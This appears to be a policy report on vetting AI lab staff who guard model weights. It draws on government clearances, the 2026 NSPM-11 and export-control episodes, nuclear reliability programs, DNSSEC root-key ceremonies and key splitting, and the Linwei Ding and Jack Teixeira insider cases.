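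Before its staff can get clearances, a company needs a facility clearance, which the government grants to companies that need access to classified information. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company. A lab with a classified contract can have the people on that contract cleared, but it can't get clearances just because it wants trustworthy staff guarding its own unclassified weights.

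A facility clearance requires the company's senior executive to hold a clearance too. That would be one large advantage over SenL, because it would close the gap that the SL5 standard leaves around chief executives.

As a rule, only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance. Noncitizens can sometimes get a limited authorization, but this is rare and doesn't cover Top Secret information. If labs adopted clearances unchanged, a scheme meant to sort people by position would exclude most foreign researchers from its upper levels.

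Gekker and colleagues propose two ways around this. The government could extend the clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or it could carry out selected parts of the investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The second option suits the labs much better because it supplies the part they can't do themselves and doesn't require citizenship.

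### How the UK divides the work

The UK gives defense contractors a larger role in monitoring people after the government vets them. A government body, United Kingdom Security Vetting, does the checks and decides who gets a clearance. The contractor then oversees its cleared staff day to day, a job British officials call aftercare.

A UK contractor's security controller has to report changes that could affect someone's clearance, such as a new partner or serious money trouble. People with Developed Vetting, the level for the most sensitive work, also have a security appraisal every year, which their line manager helps complete. The manager may notice heavy drinking or a sudden grudge against the company before either appears in a record. The *Personnel Reliability Framework* from the Industry Security Assurance Centre gives contractors guidance on this monitoring.

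This arrangement would suit an AI lab. The government could check the 30 custodians against its own files, and their managers could do the yearly appraisal. Its weakness is that managers have reasons to be lenient with people they depend on. If only four engineers know how to move the weights between sites, their manager will be slow to report that one of them is drinking. The lab could reduce the problem by having the security controller interview each custodian separately.

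### The proposals for government vetting

The SL5 Task Force accepts that private vetting may not be enough and prefers a partnership with the government. In a proposal for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Nevo goes further and calls for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to work with DCSA on a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. Nevo expects this may require exceptions to employment law and cites US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules as a precedent. The proposal also includes faster clearances for key people in the industry, so that intelligence agencies can warn them about specific threats.

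Nevo's argument for involving the government is partly economic. A lab bears only some of the damage if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and if it spends heavily on security, it may fall behind rivals that don't. This applies to personnel as much as to hardware. A lab that makes candidates wait eight months will lose some of them to a lab that can hire them next week, unless every lab has the same rule.

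Gekker and colleagues drew their agenda from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and other fields. These experts gave modest support to adapting government background checks, ranking it tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Their top ten for importance included technical measures such as confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted while a chip uses them.

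The three most prominent arguments for government help with vetting also share an author. Nevo led RAND's 2024 report, wrote the Institute for Progress proposal and is a senior author of the 2026 agenda. The case may well be right, but it has fewer independent supporters than the number of publications suggests.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that reaching SL5 takes at least five years and needs active support from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force's six-month target is compatible with that estimate only if most of the work happens before a lab decides to start. A government vetting program is one part of that work that a lab can't prepare alone.

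### The 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days, or until October 3, to develop partnerships with willing labs. These may include helping with vetting, sharing threat intelligence, and testing the labs' defenses.

Under the memorandum, the partnerships "may" include vetting, so an agency could meet the deadline without vetting anybody. The memorandum doesn't specify which jobs would qualify, who would make the final decision, or how an employee could appeal. It also doesn't require agencies to make the partnerships public, so a lab might be getting help without outsiders knowing. According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times in November that it has strict personnel vetting, but the description doesn't indicate whether the government takes part.

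Section 3(b) of the memorandum shows why some people would rather keep the government out. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's AI policy, although agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology.

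In March, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the Defense Department's dispute with the company. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes at length from the Washington Post article that reported this.

A government that vets a lab's staff could therefore gain influence over a company it is also fighting in court. It could delay vetting the people the lab most needs, or object to an employee for political reasons while citing security. There is no public evidence that it has used vetting this way, but the risk is large enough to affect how a scheme should work.

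Just Security suggests that the government could withhold its intelligence and give the lab only a recommendation about access. This would protect the government's sources but make abuse hard to detect, since neither the lab nor the employee could see the reasons. A reviewer with a clearance, independent of the agency and the lab, could read the file and confirm that the recommendation has a basis. The lab should keep the final decision, although a lab that depends on federal contracts may not feel free to ignore a negative recommendation.

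### The June 12 letter and what came after it

A week after the memorandum offered help with vetting, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter restricting foreign access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, a notice that places an export restriction on one company. The law firm calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to models and to access to them.

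Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This is a reason to worry about foreign customers, but it doesn't explain why a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's headquarters should lose access to a model she helped build. She lost access because the letter restricted it by nationality and made no exception for employees.

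Under the US "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Aerospace and semiconductor companies have worked under this rule for decades, but it is less clear how it applies to a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreign national sends a prompt and gets a reply.

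The letter drew questions from Congress within a week. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent by Rep. Liccardo's office on June 18, called the action an apparently significant new use of export control powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. The announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, explicitly covered deemed exports, so Anthropic's foreign staff could use the models again.

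In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department could therefore send a similar letter to another lab without consulting the agencies that NSPM-11 had just told to help labs with vetting. The withdrawal applied only to the two Claude models.

Just Security cites a report by The Information that administration officials had earlier floated a broader restriction, which would have barred foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. The industry objected, and the idea didn't appear in the June executive order.

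### The arrest at OpenAI

In October, the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, revived the argument. Prosecutors charged the engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room to capture conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege that the engineer had contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets the engineer's wife and infant son used to leave the country.

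These are allegations, and in mid-October the government hadn't charged him with espionage or indicated whether he acted alone. Later, The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties* reported that the FBI was considering economic espionage charges.

Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons company Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire responded by arguing again that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. But the Post reported that some OpenAI employees worried the Trump administration might press the company to stop hiring foreigners. In April, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team had called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster path to citizenship for them.

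A scheme based only on access to weights handles this case poorly, because a microphone in a meeting room picks up ideas, and many people can enter a meeting room. The case is also a possible test of vetting by conduct. According to a New York Times report quoted by Slashdot, the engineer had said on a podcast in September that he belonged to a group of Saudi technologists who advised organizations in Saudi Arabia, including a government agency. The SenL-3 rules would probably have required an employee to disclose such a role. Disclosure might have prompted a closer look, but it wouldn't have proved anything, since plenty of honest people advise public bodies in their home countries.

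### Sorting people by nationality or by position

A ban on foreign staff is simple to apply and has some basis, because a government can threaten an employee's parents more easily if they live in its territory. But citizenship is a poor guide to that risk. A naturalized American with parents in Shanghai is exposed to the same pressure as a Chinese citizen with parents there, and to more pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California. A check of contacts, travel and finances picks up these differences.

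Suppose 1,200 of the hypothetical lab's 3,000 staff are foreign nationals, and three of the 3,000 are malicious. Nobody has measured how the risk differs by nationality, so this example makes the harsh assumption that foreign staff are five times as likely to be malicious as citizens. About 1 in 520 foreign staff would then be malicious. Banning foreign staff would remove, on average, 2.3 malicious people and nearly 1,200 honest ones.

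A narrower ban, applied only to the top two levels, might exclude 60 of the 150 people there. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of those 60 was malicious is about 11 percent. The lab would lose 40 percent of its most trusted staff, and a foreign intelligence service could respond by recruiting citizens. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI, both American citizens with clearances, sold secrets to Moscow for years.

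The loss of talent would also be much larger than these numbers if fewer researchers came to the United States. Mulligan estimated that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers are American. Just Security cites the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences took their first degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. China is also recruiting these researchers, so some of those US labs turned away would probably join Chinese labs.

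Position is therefore the better basis for vetting, but a lab can't ignore nationality while export law depends on it. Just Security recommends technology control plans, the written procedures that defense and chip companies use to decide which foreign employees may see which controlled technology. Most employees never need controlled material. For each one who does, the lab can apply for a license, but it must keep that employee away from the controlled work until the license arrives.

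These limits don't track the SenL levels. A custodian at SenL-5 might move encrypted files without seeing any controlled information. A dangerous-capability tester at SenL-3 tries to get weapons information out of an unreleased model, and the model's answers may count as controlled technical data. The government's policy is to deny licenses to share technical data on military items with Chinese nationals, so Just Security expects that labs may have to keep them off some weapons tests.

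Ordinary access logs won't be enough, because an AI model can produce controlled information that wasn't in any stored file. Just Security recommends also logging users' prompts and the models' answers. A lab would have to keep one list ranking positions by the damage their holders could do, regardless of nationality, and a separate list recording which few tasks need an export license and for whom. Discrimination law is another reason to keep the second list short.

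## Custodians of nuclear material and of the internet's root key

In addition to requiring a clearance, the US government runs stricter programs for people who can reach nuclear weapons or the material inside them. RAND modeled its SL4 staff controls on one of these programs. The organization that keeps the internet's most important cryptographic key checks its people more lightly, but it arranges the work so that nobody can use the key alone.

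### The Energy Department's program

The US Energy Department oversees the sites that build and maintain the country's nuclear warheads. Its Human Reliability Program (10 CFR Part 712) covers employees and contractors whose jobs give them access to nuclear explosives or to the most sensitive quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium. It also covers people who know the weak points in a shipment's protection, so it can include a planner who never goes near a warhead. An AI lab could treat people who know the gaps in its defenses the same way.

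Everyone in the program needs a Q clearance, roughly the department's equivalent of Top Secret, and must requalify at least every 12 months. Each year a supervisor reviews their behavior, medical staff examine them, a security specialist rereads their file, and a program official weighs the results. Some also go through a counterintelligence evaluation, which can include a polygraph.

Before the doctor and psychologist start an assessment, the employer must give them a written analysis of the job's tasks to help them judge whether a condition matters for that job. The psychologist interviews the person every year and gives a written test at entry and every third year after that. Anyone who has been off sick for five days in a row must see the medical staff in person before returning to normal duties.

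People in the program take at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test every 12 months, and must appear within two hours of being notified. Anyone with a breath alcohol level of 0.02 percent must go home and stay off sensitive duties for 24 hours. Using a hallucinogen within the past five years disqualifies a person.

Supervisors use a list of 13 kinds of warning signs, from arrests and repeated money trouble to moodiness and "any unusual conduct". Almost anyone could show one of these signs in a bad month, so much depends on the supervisor's judgment. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must immediately take them off sensitive duties and bar them from the areas that hold the material, even under escort.

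This removal is a precaution and doesn't by itself justify stopping the person's pay. The program must notify them in writing within five business days. An official then investigates and either reinstates them or refers the case to someone more senior. Only the site's senior federal manager can revoke a certification. The person has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge.

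The hearing strongly favors the department. The person must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification. The judge ignores any evidence of reform since the decision and resolves doubts against the person. Someone who completes treatment for drinking or drug use can still return through a separate medical route, with three years of counseling and unannounced tests.

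The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would make Part 712, which governs the program, expire after five years, on July 13, 2031, unless the department extends it. The department planned to withdraw the change if it drew significant objections. Most of the other regulations in the package would get only one year.

### Critical and controlled positions in the military

The military's Personnel Reliability Program divides its jobs into critical and controlled positions. Critical positions require a Top Secret clearance and controlled positions a Secret one, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* notes that everyone in these positions must be a US citizen. The Department of Defense's manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), limits both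 groups to the minimum number of positions the mission requires.

The program relies on one official, usually a commander, who certifies each person and must observe them often. That official also receives reports from colleagues and medical staff, and can check police, employment and credit records. If someone's work prevents frequent observation, the official must compensate with measures such as extra interviews, drug tests or calls to a civilian employer. A lab would need similar measures for custodians who work remotely.

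Removal happens in two stages. The certifying official can suspend someone from nuclear duties without starting a case against them. A second official must approve revoking the certification, and the person can be recertified if the reason for the removal no longer exists. Under the manual, each military service sets its own drug testing rate.

### Access to commercial nuclear plants

Commercial nuclear plants are a closer match for AI labs, because private companies do most of the vetting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the rules in *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rules cover anyone who enters a plant's protected areas without an escort and anyone who could compromise its safety or security by computer, including remotely.

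Before granting access, the plant verifies the person's identity, three years of work history, credit, criminal record and references from people outside the family. Everyone also takes a psychological test. After that, the plant rechecks staff in more sensitive jobs more often, including reactor operators, armed guards, security managers, the people who approve access, and the administrators of the plant's networks.

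| Group | Psychological checks | Drug testing | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department program | Interview every year; written test every third year | At least one random test every 12 months | Full recertification every 12 months |
| Military program | Medical staff report conditions that affect reliability | Each service sets the rate | Continuous evaluation by the certifying official |
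| Nuclear plants, most staff | Written test before access | Random tests equal to 50 percent of staff each year | Criminal and credit recheck within five years; supervisor's review every year |
| Nuclear plants, sensitive group | Test and interview before access; reassessment within five years | The same | Criminal and credit recheck within three years; supervisor's review every year |

If one of these rechecks is late, the plant has to withdraw the person's access until the recheck is finished. The Energy Department is more lenient about its annual review of security files, since it can recertify someone while that review is pending.

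Everyone with access learns to recognize worrying behavior in colleagues, passes an exam on it and takes a refresher course or test about once a year. They must also report their own arrests promptly, and the plant reconsiders their access the day it receives the report. A person who loses access learns why and can ask for an independent review inside the company, but stays out in the meantime. Other plants can't admit them either, even with an escort, unless they repeat the whole initial process.

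### What the published results show

Most of the public numbers are about drugs and alcohol. *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026) cites an NRC presentation showing that 1,174 workers failed tests in 2025, the most in five years. Plants also caught a record 293 people trying to cheat on the tests. Without the number of people tested each year, the total doesn't show whether drug use is rising.

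One of the people who failed was a licensed reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. He gave a sample in a random test on July 17, 2025, and worked at the reactor two days later. The laboratory reported cocaine on July 28. Moltzen points out that no supervisor had seen a reason to test him. The random test caught someone whom behavioral observation had missed, but the result took 11 days, and an employee can take model weights out of a building much faster than that.

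The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, estimates that 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year are attempts to fool the test, usually with urine that isn't the person's own. The rule would let nuclear plants test saliva instead, because staff can watch the person give the sample. Plants also check the testing laboratories by sending them disguised samples with known contents, and every year the laboratories get some wrong. AI labs could test the companies that run their background checks in the same way, by submitting an invented candidate with a hidden conviction.

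The NRC also proposes cutting the random testing rate for most plant employees from 50 to 25 percent a year, while keeping it at 50 percent for contractors and employees in critical roles. It argues that 35 years of data show few positive results among ordinary employees. New York State objected that the agency hadn't properly analyzed the effects.

The rate is the number of tests divided by the number of workers, so some workers get tested twice and others not at all. If a plant draws names from the full list each time, the proposal would cut a worker's chance of being tested at least once in a year from about 39 percent to 22 percent. The proposal also covers access authorization, so the recheck rules in the table may change too.

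Plants must audit their access programs about every two years, and every year for services that contractors perform off-site. The NRC is cutting back its own inspections, though. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the agency is retiring its separate inspection procedures for access authorization and fitness for duty, and will reduce routine security inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. The NRC says inspectors will still sample work in areas such as access control and fitness for duty.

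Less evidence is available on the military program. The services report to the Pentagon every year, and officials look for worrying trends in decertification, but recent totals don't seem to be public. The best-documented complaint is about paperwork. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Healthy Crew*, Maj. Gen. Garrett Harencak called the program "overly bureaucratic" and blamed this on people's wish to pass inspections.

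The Air Force's Personnel Reliability Program covered 12,000 airmen in 2012, and individual bases had added their own requirements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked* describes how the Air Force rewrote its manual to remove these additions. A later version, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, is another attempt to simplify the decisions. The Pentagon's manual now bars units from adding requirements. A lab could easily accumulate extra requirements too if its security staff are judged on completed forms.

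These results don't show how many thieves or saboteurs the programs have stopped, because nobody can count the people who would have stolen something if they had passed the screening. They are decent evidence that random tests find drug users whom supervisors miss, but much weaker evidence that the programs stop spies.

### Why people might hide health problems

An engineer in the Energy Department's program who starts taking antidepressants has to tell the medical staff immediately. They may clear her the same week or recommend taking her off sensitive duties. If she is taken off them, her pay doesn't automatically stop, but her colleagues will notice that she no longer goes into the vault. If she expects disclosure to hurt her career, she has a reason to keep quiet or to avoid treatment.

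Critics often make this complaint about reliability programs, but the evidence is mostly indirect. FEDweek describes a similar problem among Air Force aircrew. Fliers who sought mental health treatment faced long evaluations and mandatory waiting periods, which held back their promotions and training. The Air Force now allows up to 60 days of treatment before a flier needs a waiver to return. The change shows that the service thought its old rules did some harm, but not how many fliers or missile crew members hid their problems.

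Restricting who sees medical information can reduce the incentive to hide it. The Energy Department keeps psychological records separate from other medical files and limits who can read them. In the military program, a victim of sexual assault can confide in medical staff, who can recommend a suspension without revealing the reason. A lab with a medical program could go further and have the doctor tell the security team only whether a custodian is fit for work that week.

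### The internet's root key

When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system. An attacker who forges the answer can send them to a fake site. DNSSEC prevents this by adding digital signatures to the answers. The operator of .org vouches for the keys of the sites under it, and the operator of the root, the level above .org and .com, vouches for the key of .org.

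No higher authority certifies the root's public key, so software that checks signatures must come with that key already installed. Someone who stole the matching private key could forge signatures that this software would accept for any site, but they would still have to get the forged answers to their victims.

Public Technical Identifiers, an affiliate of the internet coordinating body ICANN, looks after the private key. Staff use it in scheduled ceremonies, following a script in front of witnesses. The affiliate's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy*, updated in October 2025, lists seven trusted roles. System administrators run the equipment, safe controllers open the safes, and crypto officers hold the credentials that activate the key. A ceremony administrator leads each session and an internal witness observes it. Recovery key share holders each keep part of what is needed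 to restore the key from a backup. Operations security staff enforce the personnel policy.

The policy also divides decisions about people, so nobody can both add someone to the eligibility list and let them in. ICANN's human resources department runs background checks through an outside company, operations security tracks who is eligible, and a separate manager approves entry to the buildings. That manager also reviews the list of people in the main ceremony roles every year.

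Background checks cover criminal history, finances and professional references, as far as the law of the person's country allows. The operator repeats them at least every five years, compared with every 13 months for a SenL-5 custodian. The policy doesn't require medical exams, psychological tests or drug tests.

The policy is also clearer than the SL5 standard about what should count against someone. It lists ten grounds for considering rejection, including any past conviction for a computer crime and a pattern of unpaid debts within the past five years. The SenL-5 candidate's $80,000 debt probably wouldn't count against her if she had kept up her payments. Rejection isn't automatic, and human resources has to discuss the findings with the person.

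Violations can lead to discipline, up to dismissal, depending on how serious and frequent they are. When a worker is dismissed, a guard escorts them out, the operator immediately tells all staff, and administrators cancel access rights and change lock combinations where needed. Contractors who haven't passed the checks may enter the secure buildings only under a trusted person's direct supervision.

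### How splitting a key works

An organization can split a key so that using it requires a chosen number of people. In a simple version, the key is a large number, marked by the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each holder gets a different point on the line. Two holders can draw the line and read off the key, but one holder learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Replacing the line with a curve can raise the number of holders required to three or more.

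The table below shows the effect of this for a hypothetical key with seven holders. Each holder has a 1 in 100 chance of being malicious and a 1 in 10 chance of being unavailable on the day, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that malicious holders can use the key | Chance that nobody can use it that day |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds the whole key | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Seven people each hold the whole key | 1 in 15 | 1 in 10 million |
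| Any three of seven can use it | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 5,700 |
| All seven must take part | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 2 |

Requiring three of seven custodians is a good compromise, since it is much safer than trusting one person and rarely locks the organization out. A single custodian would be as safe only if vetting could reduce the chance that they were malicious to 1 in 29,000 or less.

The numbers depend heavily on the holders being independent. A foreign intelligence service that wants the key won't stop after recruiting one of them. If it had a 20 percent chance of recruiting each holder, its chance of recruiting at least three of the seven would be about 15 percent. Holders who all work for one company can also be pressured by the same boss, so it helps to choose some from outside.

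Public Technical Identifiers still requires vetting even though the key is split, and its policy warns that neglecting personnel security would put multi-person control at risk. Splitting the key does limit the harm one bad hire can do, which is probably part of the reason the operator can rely on a check every five years. Another reason may be the difficulty of checking people in many countries.

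### What would work for model weights

Nuclear sites can weigh and count their material, so a theft eventually leaves a shortage. Stealing model weights by copying them leaves the original files in place, so a lab needs to record every copy and limit outgoing data. It also has to take a suspect off duty sooner than a nuclear site would, because suspending them can't recover a copy that has already left.

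The root key is small and can stay inside a protected device, and its operator can plan each use weeks ahead, but a lab uses model weights on thousands of chips all day. The lab can require dual authorization by splitting the key that decrypts its stored copies (see the section on monitoring), but this doesn't protect the weights once a machine has decrypted them to run the model. The hardware and the Weight Enclave's other controls have to protect them then.

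Ceremonies therefore suit rare operations, such as moving a new model to another site, restoring a backup or replacing the encryption keys. If the invented lab held ten a month, with four people for two hours each, they would take 80 hours of staff time. But if the 120 people at SenL-4 each started five research jobs a day and a second person spent five minutes checking each job, the checks would take 50 hours a day, and the approvers would soon stop reading the requests.

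The most useful nuclear rule for a lab may be one about avoiding the need for sensitive positions. Before nominating an extra job for the Energy Department's program, a manager must look for tighter controls that would make the designation unnecessary, and use them if practicable. A lab could, for example, use hardware that keeps weights encrypted even from administrators. It might then rate some cluster engineers lower, provided they can't switch the protection off, which would spare them the interviews and travel notices.

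Nuclear plants keep a separate list of people who may enter each vital area, and a manager must reapprove each list at least every 31 days. The same rule for computer permissions would solve much of the problem of staff keeping access they no longer need. An engineer who got administrator rights during an outage in February would lose them by late March unless a manager decided she still needed them.

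The plants recheck network administrators and the people who approve access every three years, just as they do reactor operators and armed guards, which also supports a high rating for such engineers. The rule about late checks would also work at AI labs, since software could suspend an account on the day a screening expires.

Surprise checks need adjusting for a group as small as 30 custodians. If a lab searched each custodian exactly once a year, anyone searched in January would know they wouldn't be searched again that year. The lab should instead keep everyone in the draw after each search and guarantee a minimum number of searches. Members of a small group can also work out the pattern by telling each other when they were checked, which is why the NRC wants plants with few staff to join a shared testing pool run by an outside administrator. Several AI labs could set up a similar pool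 for surprise audits.

Fitness-for-duty checks transfer least well to AI labs. A drunk reactor operator can cause an accident within minutes, whereas a tired custodian's mistake usually has to get past a second person. The checks also won't catch a capable spy, who will be sober and pass the medical exam. Addiction can lead to debt or blackmail, but a lab can look for signs of money trouble without urine tests. The law also limits what private employers may ask about health. The five-year ban on hallucinogens would probably exclude more good candidates than bad ones.

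## Two insiders caught late: Linwei Ding at Google and Jack Teixeira in the Air National Guard

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files out of the company for almost a year, and Google found out months after he finished. Jack Teixeira, a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents online while holding a Top Secret clearance. Google had logs of Ding's uploads all along, and Teixeira's supervisors had already told him to stop reading intelligence he didn't need.

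### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his duties included making graphics chips run AI tasks efficiently. He could therefore read confidential material about the hardware, the software, and the AI models they supported.

Ding began uploading files to a personal cloud account on May 21, 2022, and continued until the following spring. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files when they first charged him in March 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. By June 2026 their count was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

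A jury convicted Ding of stealing details of Google's AI chips, its graphics-chip systems, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A rival could use these secrets to build better machines for training a model, but would still have to train it, because the secrets did not include model weights.

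The two sides disagreed about how well Google had protected the files. Prosecutors wrote that only employees whose work related to the secrets could open them. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury evidently thought Google had done enough, since information needs reasonable protection to count as a trade secret. But if the defense was right about even some of the files, grading jobs by access would have put a huge number of people in the same tier as Ding.

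### Nineteen months in Google's logs

Google had software to detect confidential data leaving its network. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a Google security manager testified that Ding had moved the text in a way that removed the signs it came from Google. It isn't public whether Facade, Google's system for detecting unusual access, ever flagged Ding. He had a legitimate reason to open many of these documents, so his reading may have looked like ordinary work.

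Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese startup offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. He spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and met investors there on the startup's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company.

On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files from China, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator on December 8 that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He also signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's non-public information. That day, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his US office to make it look as if he were there.

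Google seems to have accepted Ding's sworn statement that he no longer had the files, without searching his earlier uploads. He had kept the stolen files, and he then downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26.

Ding's public pitch for Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing that November finally exposed him. One of his slides claimed that fewer than ten people in the world had built or could build such a system, according to The Wire China. Google learned of the presentation on December 29, cut off his access and searched his network history, where it found uploads going back more than 19 months. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

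### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20 but upheld the trade secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He wrote that there was no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

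Government vetting for links to foreign intelligence might have found nothing on Ding, because on the judge's reading he was stealing for himself and his startup.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding was also fined $2,500 according to Miller, or $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google suffered no actual loss (MLex, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*).

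Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison, but a lab probably shouldn't rely on that threat to deter someone who hopes to get rich from its technology.

### Would a higher level have stopped Ding?

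A lab might have put Ding at SenL-2, because chip designs are not model weights and aren't obviously security-critical infrastructure. His knowledge of how to build a training cluster would support SenL-3, for the same reason that the pretraining researcher's knowledge does. If he could also change the software on machines that hold weights, he would belong at SenL-4 with the cluster administrators.

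SenL-3 would have required Ding to report foreign contacts and limited his outside jobs. Signing another agreement wouldn't have changed much, because he ignored his Google employment agreement, which already barred outside work that conflicted with the company's business.

Rescreening would have had a better chance of catching Ding. With checks at most 18 months apart, at least one would have fallen between the startup's offer in June 2022 and his exposure. It would probably have found nothing unusual in US court and credit records. A search of Chinese company registers might have turned up Zhisuan. An interviewer could also have asked about his five months in China, but the standard includes interviews only at SenL-4 and above.

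An FBI agent told the jury that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president he had listed as a business reference. A lab that interviews references should find their contact details itself, because an impostor can fool even a good interviewer.

Better monitoring would probably have reduced the loss without preventing it. Even if an analyst had questioned Ding on the day he left for China in October 2022, Ding would already have had five months' worth of files, covering nearly half of the upload period. Blocking uploads to personal accounts from computers that can open sensitive documents would have helped sooner, because it wouldn't depend on recognizing the files.

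Google's clearest missed opportunity was the December 8 interview. Google could have required investigators to search a person's full upload history before accepting any explanation. That search would have revealed the theft three weeks earlier and perhaps kept the files off Ding's own computer. This requirement would also take little work, since it applies only to people the company has already caught moving files.

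### Teixeira's job and what it let him read

Teixeira joined the Air National Guard in 2019 and worked in an intelligence unit at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. He helped maintain computer networks that carried intelligence reports, so he needed a Top Secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence. He also used that access to read reports unrelated to that work, on subjects such as the war in Ukraine.

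Prosecutors say Jack Teixeira began sharing classified information with other users of Discord, a chat platform, around January 2022. He was 21 and an airman first class when the FBI arrested him in April 2023. That is one of the lowest ranks, and it was a poor guide to the damage he could do.

The Air Force Inspector General's 2023 report describes how Jack Teixeira's unit did not clearly separate maintaining the system from reading what was on it. The unit gave support staff weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand the mission. Many AI labs could make the same mistake by inviting infrastructure engineers to talks about unreleased research to help them understand the work they support. The Inspector General also found weak supervision on night shifts, when one person could be alone in the secure area for hours.

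### The warnings that stayed in the unit

In September 2022, a colleague saw Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence, and his superiors told him to stop. In October they ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence after he asked very specific questions at a briefing. In January 2023, a sergeant saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. Prosecutors later filed the unit's memos on all three incidents in court.

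The Inspector General found that some people in Teixeira's chain of command knew of as many as four worrying incidents. A smaller group knew most of what had happened and deliberately withheld the full details from security officials, fearing the officials might overreact. The Inspector General concluded that if any of them had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months.

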